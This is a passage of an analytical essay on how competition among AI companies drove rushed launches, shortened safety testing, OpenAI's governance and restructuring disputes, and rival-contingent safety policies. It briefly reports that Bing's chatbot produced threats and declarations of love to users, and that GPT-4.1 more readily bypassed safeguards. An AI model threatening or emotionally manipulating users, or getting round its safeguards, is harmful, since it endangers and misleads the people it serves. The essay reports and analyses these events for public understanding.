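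The safety argument for secrecy could cover nearly every trade secret an AI company has, so it needs support from what the company does. A developer worried mainly about what its model could do would hold back the product as well as the paper. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 on the day it published the report, and Microsoft had already been using the model in Bing for five weeks. OpenAI had, however, spent months testing GPT-4 first. But disclosing the model's size would hardly have helped anyone misuse the product, while competitors could have used it to estimate what they had to spend. Keeping the training data secret may also have made it harder for copyright holders to sue, a benefit unrelated to safety or competition.

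Research on weaknesses in a competitor's model is another mixed case. Publishing a security flaw before the competitor has fixed it could help attackers, which justifies a delay of a few weeks but not suppressing the work permanently.

### The ChatGPT launch

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees to put safety first, trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not offer it to the public. It later wrote that it had decided to use the model for safety research, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities even without publishing how they worked.

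OpenAI had unreleased chatbots too, and planned to launch some of them with GPT-4 in early 2023. In mid-November 2022, its leaders suddenly told staff to release one within two weeks, using an updated version of an older model. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in February 2023 that some executives worried that rivals would upstage them with their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready (column reprinted in Picciano, 2023, *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*). The executives also thought that user feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one.

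In June 2026, Reuters reported that the rival was Anthropic and that rumours of its chatbot had prompted Altman to order a competing product as fast as possible, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. One person told Reuters that staff suddenly had two weeks to release it. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they were published more than three years apart and agree on the timing and the motive.

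The rumour was right that Anthropic had a chatbot. But Anthropic had kept it from the public for about half a year, and neither account includes evidence that a release was near. OpenAI's leaders may have known more than their employees told reporters, but the published evidence suggests that they inferred Anthropic's plans from its capabilities, much as American analysts had done with Soviet missile factories.

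OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Many OpenAI employees expected little from it, since Meta had recently released two AI systems that flopped, one of which it withdrew after three days. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users within about two months.

Anthropic had held Claude back while it was ahead of anything the public could use. OpenAI, fearing that Anthropic would release a chatbot, hurried to release ChatGPT, which weakened Anthropic's reason for waiting. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had begun to offer Claude because publicly available models had narrowed the gap, so OpenAI's release was part of the reason for Anthropic's.

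The launch probably added little risk, because the model was weaker than GPT-4 and customers had been using similar ones for months. OpenAI has also long argued that gradual release is safer than keeping a system in the laboratory until it is very powerful, because developers learn how people misuse it while it can still do little harm. That is a good argument for releasing a weak model before a strong one, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to do so in two weeks.

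### Google and Microsoft respond

Google had been cautious about chatbots. In 2020 it judged one called Meena too risky to release, and it later offered another, LaMDA, to only a small number of people. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". An internal presentation listed plans for more than 20 new products in 2023, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted by Khaleej Times. Google set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", pressed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster, and planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. By the company's own analysis, its tools were worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, sexual or violent content.

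That December, Jen Gennai, who led the group that applied Google's AI principles, told its members that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness, according to a Bloomberg investigation in Insurance Journal, *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google therefore lowered only some of its standards, despite the hurry.

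Employees who tried Google's new chatbot, Bard, reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. In February one of them asked the company not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process said Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the risks (Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint from *The New York Times*). Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to the document before passing it to senior leaders. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March as an "experiment". It said it had limited the release because of these debates, and some employees believed Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

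Hurrying had already hurt Google. In February, an advertisement for Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

At Microsoft, the pressure started before ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw an early version of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and pushed every product team to adopt AI. That October, an executive, John Montgomery, told the company's Ethics and Society team that there was very strong pressure from the top to put OpenAI's models "into customers' hands at a very high speed" (Axios' *Microsoft, Google race to bring generative AI to the office* (2023)). Microsoft was reorganising the team at the time and laid off its remaining members in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, who was in charge of responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

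Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing on 7 February 2023. "The race starts today," Nadella told reporters, according to Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*. Google had announced Bard the day before to get in first. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended early release by saying that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" and that people had to test it (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Within days, the chatbot was producing threats and declarations of love in long conversations, and Microsoft limited their length. Public use revealed a fault that Microsoft had failed to fix in private, but the company's ethicists had been warning about the planned chatbot since the previous spring, so it did not need a public release to learn that there would be problems.

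In March Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later", as Communications Today reports. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run just because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

Schillace's claim is one of the few that can be checked against later events. Bing launched its chatbot six weeks before Bard, but Bing's share of web searches was about 3% at the time and still below 4% a year later. Google's search revenue kept growing. Anthropic released Claude months after ChatGPT and had moved ahead of OpenAI in coding tools by late 2025. By then the lead had changed hands so often that Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* compared the race to musical chairs. But ChatGPT came before Bing, Bard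 and Claude, and it was still the most popular chatbot three years later. Being first may have helped OpenAI win users, but these results don't suggest that a few weeks settle the outcome.

### How much the fear changed

Fear of rivals helped create the race in early 2023. Memos urging faster approval of AI products also circulated at Meta, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the competition "a race to the bottom" in the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. The term fits Google fairly well, since the company lowered its standards in response to a competitor's product.

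But OpenAI had already planned to release chatbots with GPT-4 in early 2023, and Microsoft was pushing hard before it had heard of ChatGPT. Google would probably have faced much the same threat by March. OpenAI's worry about Anthropic therefore seems to have started the race three or four months early. Google might have used those months to finish its reviews, or it might have rushed in the same way once the threat appeared.

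Secrecy may have spread in a similar way. A laboratory that publishes gets its competitors' research in return, and it gets less each time one of them stops publishing. OpenAI had benefited from Google's papers and then disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4. Two years later, the *Financial Times* reported on DeepMind's embargo. Google's investors were also complaining that it had given up its early lead, so OpenAI's silence was at most part of the reason for the embargo.

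### From months to days

In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others promised the White House they would test new models before releasing them. OpenAI then wrote a procedure for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Its first big chance to apply the procedure was GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024. According to a *Washington Post* article in the Sun Journal, testers had one week, and the company had sent invitations to the launch party before they began. One person familiar with the matter said, "We basically failed at the process."

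A member of the testing team, speaking for OpenAI, replied that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had arranged for evaluators in several cities to stand by. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that had already passed. This was a sensible precaution, because a bad result would not force anyone to choose between safety and the launch date. But it could help only if a week was long enough for a bad result to show up, and OpenAI's internal safety advisers had been warned that they would have little time to study the findings. OpenAI said it had not cut corners and would allow more time in future.

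Nobody in the *Post*'s article blamed a particular rival. But that September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which opened the day after the launch. If so, OpenAI rushed its tests to win attention, not because anyone thought Google was about to build something dangerous. OpenAI's safety report, published that August, rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium, and the company's rules allowed it to release models with that rating.

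In April 2025 eight people who tested models for OpenAI, some of them employees, told the *Financial Times* that they now had days for tests that used to take months. They had been given six months for GPT-4, and some of them had found worrying capabilities only after two months. For o3, a new reasoning model, some had less than a week (JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025)). They blamed competition for the shorter deadlines. One said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

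OpenAI's testing methods also drew complaints. The company had promised to check whether someone could make its models more dangerous by training them further, for example on biology, but had done this only for older, less capable models. It also tested unfinished versions and then released later ones, which it said were nearly identical. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month, OpenAI said that it was now improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that automated tests could keep up while experts continued to do "deep dives".

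Automation is a reasonable justification for shorter testing when testers already know what dangers to look for. Automated tests can run thousands of questions about pathogens on a model overnight, and a small update to a model that has passed may not need another six months of testing. The justification is weaker for dangers nobody has thought of, because an automated test can measure only what someone has designed it to measure. The people who needed two months to find problems in GPT-4 were exploring a new kind of system. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many serious problems it discovered after release and whether its automated tests had missed them.

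AI companies also became less consistent about publishing safety reports. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI found the model three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse. SplxAI sells tests for weaknesses in AI systems, so it had an interest in finding faults. In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025).

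### OpenAI's own code red

In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had outperformed GPT-5 on several industry tests, according to UnHerd. Altman told staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to delay work on advertising, autonomous agents and other projects.

This claim of urgency had better evidence than most. The rival models were on sale, anyone could test them, and Gemini was gaining users quickly. Published accounts of the memo do not mention any change to a safety rule. Altman made room for the extra work by postponing other products, an option leaders rarely mention when they argue that a commitment must be dropped. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later but said it had been working on the model for months.

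Google had built Gemini while racing to catch up after declaring its own code red in 2022 (Fortune, 2026). ChatGPT, which OpenAI had rushed out for fear of a rival, had helped provoke Google into becoming a much stronger competitor than that rival within three years. Google had the money, chips and researchers to become a serious competitor anyway, so OpenAI can't have created this threat alone. By August 2026 Google had fallen behind again, and its co-founder Sergey Brin was urging staff to catch up, as he had after ChatGPT's release (Euronext).

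In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex as part of an effort to regain its lead in AI coding. A watchdog group accused the company of breaking California's new AI safety law with the release, which OpenAI denied (Fortune (2026)). That August, however, while still competing closely with Anthropic, OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

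## 2023–2026: who controls OpenAI

When OpenAI took investors' money in 2019, it promised that its nonprofit board would control the new company. In November 2023 the board used its most important power by dismissing Altman, but he returned within five days. A year later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, either of whom could have sued to block it.

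### The board's powers on paper

The nonprofit's board could hire and fire the chief executive. On the day it dismissed Altman, OpenAI (2023) stressed that most of the board's members were independent and held no equity. The board could also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's existing licences would end at that point, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

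Altman presented this arrangement as a safeguard against himself. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, as quoted in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023).

But the board did not control what the company needed to keep running. Employees could leave, Microsoft supplied the computers, and investors could refuse to put in more money.

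### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chairman. The four were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

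Three of the directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023 explained their decision under oath in 2026. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". McCauley testified that the directors had doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when they expected the stakes to rise, according to Piedmont Exedra. Toner had already said in a 2024 podcast that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

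The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had not dismissed its chief executive out of concern about safety or "the pace of development". But a board can't check what its chief executive tells it about safety or rivals if it can't believe him.

Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Investors also pressed for his return. The employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. OpenAI's lawyers later wrote that there was "zero support" for the claim that money was the staff's only motive. They may be right, since employees could have been loyal to OpenAI and also wanted to sell their shares.

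Two of the people who signed had other reasons. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, feared that her colleagues would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a press report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Campbell's premise that a rival would do more harm weakened the board's position, because directors who care about safety have a reason to give in if dismissing the chief executive would send the staff to a less careful company.

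Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Fortune (2024) reported that WilmerHale concluded that the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that "his conduct did not mandate removal". WilmerHale also found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. The philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The consumer group Public Citizen told California's attorney general that the board seemed to have been replaced for trying to do its job.

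OpenAI answered that the nonprofit was now stronger, with more independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than those who had left.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". That wording based the amount on what OpenAI had in mid-2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips.

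In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to the promised 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that year OpenAI also dissolved the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked. Campbell testified that about half of its members left rather than take other jobs at OpenAI.

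OpenAI could end this commitment without claiming urgency, because it had never published a schedule for the 20% or a way to measure it. Outsiders could not see the shortfall until employees talked to reporters.

### Three versions of a new structure

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) set out a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, although that restriction had been much of the reason for the structure in 2019.

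Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that he feared a separate, rich nonprofit would give the corporation too much freedom to become a "normal company".

Some investors' contracts set deadlines for OpenAI to restructure. Those who provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank reserved the right to cut its investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore faced real deadlines, but it had agreed to them.

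In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company would still become a public benefit corporation, and investors would still get ordinary shares. The investors accepted this, so they probably cared more about the shares than about who appointed the directors.

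The same announcement removed the profit caps. Altman wrote that they had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This argument is weak. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors never reach the caps, so keeping them makes little difference. If OpenAI does earn an enormous fortune, the caps would work as the founders intended. Investors' wish for unlimited returns explains the change better.

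Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a letter, which Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* first made public. Their argument relied much more on competition from rivals than the December announcement had. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company had changed its structure in 2019 because it would otherwise "be overtaken by far better funded for-profit enterprises". In 2019 OpenAI had cited the cost of computing and named no rival.

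The lawyers cited more than $12 billion that Musk's company xAI had raised, $65 billion that Meta might spend that year, and $75 billion from Google. These figures indicate how much competitors could spend, but not that any of them was close to AGI or ahead of OpenAI, which had the most popular chatbot in the world. The lawyers also wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure, but they named none and gave no amounts.

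Their claim that GPT-3, released in 2020, cost billions of dollars to develop looks wrong. By OpenAI's account five months earlier, it had raised only about $1.3 billion by then, counting donations, computing credits and investment.

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Before the conversion, the nonprofit had been entitled to everything above the caps. It now shares in gains like any other stockholder, and it gets extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation therefore has far more money to spend early on, but would get much less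 if OpenAI became as profitable as its founders had imagined.

The board also lost some of its power over Microsoft. Under a new agreement between the companies, an independent panel has to verify any declaration that OpenAI has achieved AGI, and Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel agrees.

The table sorts the reasons OpenAI gave at each step.

| Date | Step | Reason in OpenAI's words | Kind of reason |
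|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Plan for a public benefit corporation | "We once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined" | Need for capital |
| December 2024 | Ordinary shares for investors | Investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" | Investor demand |
| 5 May 2025 | Nonprofit keeps control | "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general | Outside pressure |
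| 5 May 2025 | End of the profit caps | "a world of many great AGI companies" | Number of rivals |
| 15 May 2025 | Defence of the plan to California | The need to "compete with far better funded conventional for-profit businesses" | Rivals' money and investor demand |
| October 2025 | Conversion completed | "the structure to raise capital and attract and retain the talent" | Need for capital |

OpenAI argued that others were spending a great deal and that it had to match them. It did not estimate how many months ahead or behind any competitor was, or when one might build AGI, so none of its reasons was strictly a claim that competitors were close.

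### What the attorneys general obtained

In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, who held the office, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) list the terms on which the two states agreed not to object. The main ones are:

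- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and see its information.
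- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's legal mission or a cut in its own voting rights.

California can also hire experts to review such changes at OpenAI's expense, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes. The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations, under which shareholders' interests would count too.

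The terms have weaknesses, though. Seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the corporation's board after the conversion, so they were mostly supervising themselves. California requires those directors to take annual training on whom they owe their duties to, but lets the corporation's compliance officer help provide it. The nonprofit's rights depend on a special class of shares, which its board could give up. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

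These terms would not have saved the board in 2023, either. It already had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it lost the dispute because the staff and Microsoft could carry on without it. The committee's power to stop a release may hold up better, since employees are less likely to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of their chief executive.

Under Delaware's terms, the corporation will also use the principles of the 2018 Charter, including the stop-and-assist promise that OpenAI left out of its April 2026 principles. Certain events require 21 days' notice to California, but a change to the Charter is not one of them. California asked only that the corporation publish the Charter. The foundation's stake also fell during 2026, to about 22.5%.

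### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had sued in 2024, arguing that his donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use the money for its intended purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking that trust and enriching themselves. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion before a trial. But according to Fortune, she strongly indicated that she would be inclined to stop the conversion if such a trust existed.

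The trial ran in Oakland, California, from late April to 18 May 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk wanted the court to order up to $134 billion paid to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the conversion. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. Molo also questioned Brockman about a journal entry saying it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Brockman had once asked himself in his notes how he could reach $1 billion, and he disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

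Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money needed to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI's lawyers said the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reports. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that OpenAI needed huge amounts of computing power for commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman assumed, as advocates of the 2019 change had, that OpenAI had to build the most advanced systems itself.

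Musk's own conduct weakened his case. In the 2017 emails he had demanded most of the equity in a for-profit OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury Musk had said he wanted full control only at first but would not sign a contract saying so. When the other founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Altman said, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Quartz (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged he had known about early talks on a for-profit structure but testified that Altman had reassured him at the time. Musk's earlier support for a for-profit company makes it hard to believe that he objected to the idea in principle, though it doesn't settle whether the one OpenAI built was lawful.

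David Schizer, a former Columbia law dean whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked which part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more.

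The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and they stopped at the first question on the verdict form without reaching these issues, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to sue over a breach of trust. He argued that the breach was complete, or at least apparent to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019.

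The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims as untimely. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached it.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the decision "a substantive one". It did make a finding about what Musk knew and when, but it did not approve OpenAI's structure. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He may find it difficult to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Goldman reports that the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. Even if Musk won on timing, the question of the trust would probably only go back for another trial.

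### Did anyone test the claim?

Three bodies had the power to refuse OpenAI's restructuring. One was its own board, which approved the final terms unanimously. The directors had financial advisers but were judging their own plan, and nearly all of them would also run the new corporation. The court could have undone the conversion, but it dismissed the case without asking whether OpenAI had an alternative.

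The attorneys general came closest to examining whether OpenAI could have raised enough money without converting. Jennings lists three concerns in the review: whether the safety mission would come first, whether the nonprofit would keep control, and whether it would get a fair deal. The fundraising question was not among them, and neither state published a finding on it or anything showing that it had asked for the names and terms of the investors who had declined.

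Still, their intervention accidentally tested part of the claim. In December 2024 OpenAI had presented ending nonprofit control as part of what it needed to finance its work. Five months later it agreed to keep that control, and investors did not leave. The company was worth about $500 billion when it converted in October 2025 and $852 billion by the following May. OpenAI evidently did not have to end nonprofit control to raise money.

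A serious objection to this reading is that investors may have accepted the nonprofit's control because they had watched it fail in 2023 and did not expect it to constrain them. If so, their investment shows only that they could tolerate a weak board.

Nobody tested the case for removing the profit caps even in this indirect way. OpenAI had raised $13 billion from Microsoft with caps in place, and it could have offered new investors higher caps. Some would surely have refused, but no outside body required OpenAI to find out how many.

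## 2025–2026: safety policies that depend on competitors

Around the time OpenAI's restructuring settled who could enforce its promises, several of the largest AI companies rewrote their safety promises. In some of the new versions, what the company would do depended on its rivals' actions.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Thousands of its employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. That October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles.

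Google deleted the promise on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post, citing a "global competition" for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google now promised human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights instead of ruling out particular uses. Hassabis and his co-founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014.

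Manyika and Hassabis did not say which rival was close or how the pledge had slowed Google down. A ban on building weapons does not obviously delay research on general-purpose models. Their argument makes more sense if they were worried that democratic governments would lack good military AI, but those governments had other suppliers. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all opened their models to American defence work in the last two months of 2024, so Google's closest competitors for these contracts were American.

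Human Rights Watch replied that the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. It was right that nothing outside Google prevented the reversal, but this does not answer the argument about democracies.

### Clauses at DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI

On the day Google dropped the pledge, DeepMind published a new version of its safety framework, a company's policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. DeepMind argued that some safeguards do society much less good if only one developer uses them. It recommended these safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted something similar.

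A framework Meta published the same week reserved its most serious category for models that would *uniquely* enable someone to cause a catastrophe. Meta's model is no longer unique if a competitor has already released one that gives an attacker the same help, so Meta's obligations can shrink without Meta changing or announcing anything. This is reasonable for misuse, for the same reason that OpenAI released more of GPT-2 once others could build it.

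OpenAI added a more explicit clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, which governs its tests for catastrophic risks. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

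A rumour about a rival's plans, like the one that hurried the launch of ChatGPT, would not meet these conditions, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. The last condition also ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of the careless developer, so a single reckless release could in principle let every company with such a clause lower its safeguards to just above the reckless company's level. The reasoning also works less well for loss of control than for misuse, because a second developer's badly controlled system adds a danger of its own, however many others already exist.

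### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company with a framework of this kind and that 11 others have followed. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic would pause if its models were about to reach the next level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. As late as May 2025, in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

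Anthropic's commitments always had an exception for competitors. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate. As Williams and Freund point out, this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

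The promise led Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched these safeguards on in May 2025 to meet the third safety level. When it announced the next major version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost.

### The argument for version 3.0

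Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else did. It now argued that the danger to society comes from all AI developers together, and that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others kept training and releasing models without strong ones, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic called this a collective action problem and concluded that it could not promise on its own to take all the precautions that the industry as a whole needed.

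In terms of the first section's inequality, Anthropic argued that *R*, the risk if a careless rival leads, is much higher than *D*, the risk if Anthropic leads with imperfect safeguards, and that a pause would make the rival more likely to lead. It gave no figures for *R*, *D*, or how much more likely a pause would make the rival to lead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Competitors were moving fast, but Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in coding tools a few months earlier. The policy's argument also requires rivals to go ahead *without strong safeguards* while Anthropic waits.

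Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, and the same sentence is in version 3.4, from July 2026. Few organisations are so frank about the evidence when they loosen a commitment. But the old exception already covered a rival that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic did not need a new policy for that case. The rewrite mattered most for cases in which Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing.

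Anthropic's announcement also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Another reason was that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so evidence of danger was not leading to regulation as Anthropic had hoped.

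Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the safeguards that later levels might need. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. That would be true even if Anthropic had no competitors, but a company without competitors could wait until such security existed, so competition is still the reason for not waiting. Anthropic's experience with the third level had been fairly encouraging, and it published no estimate of how long a pause at the next level would last or how much of its lead it would lose by pausing.

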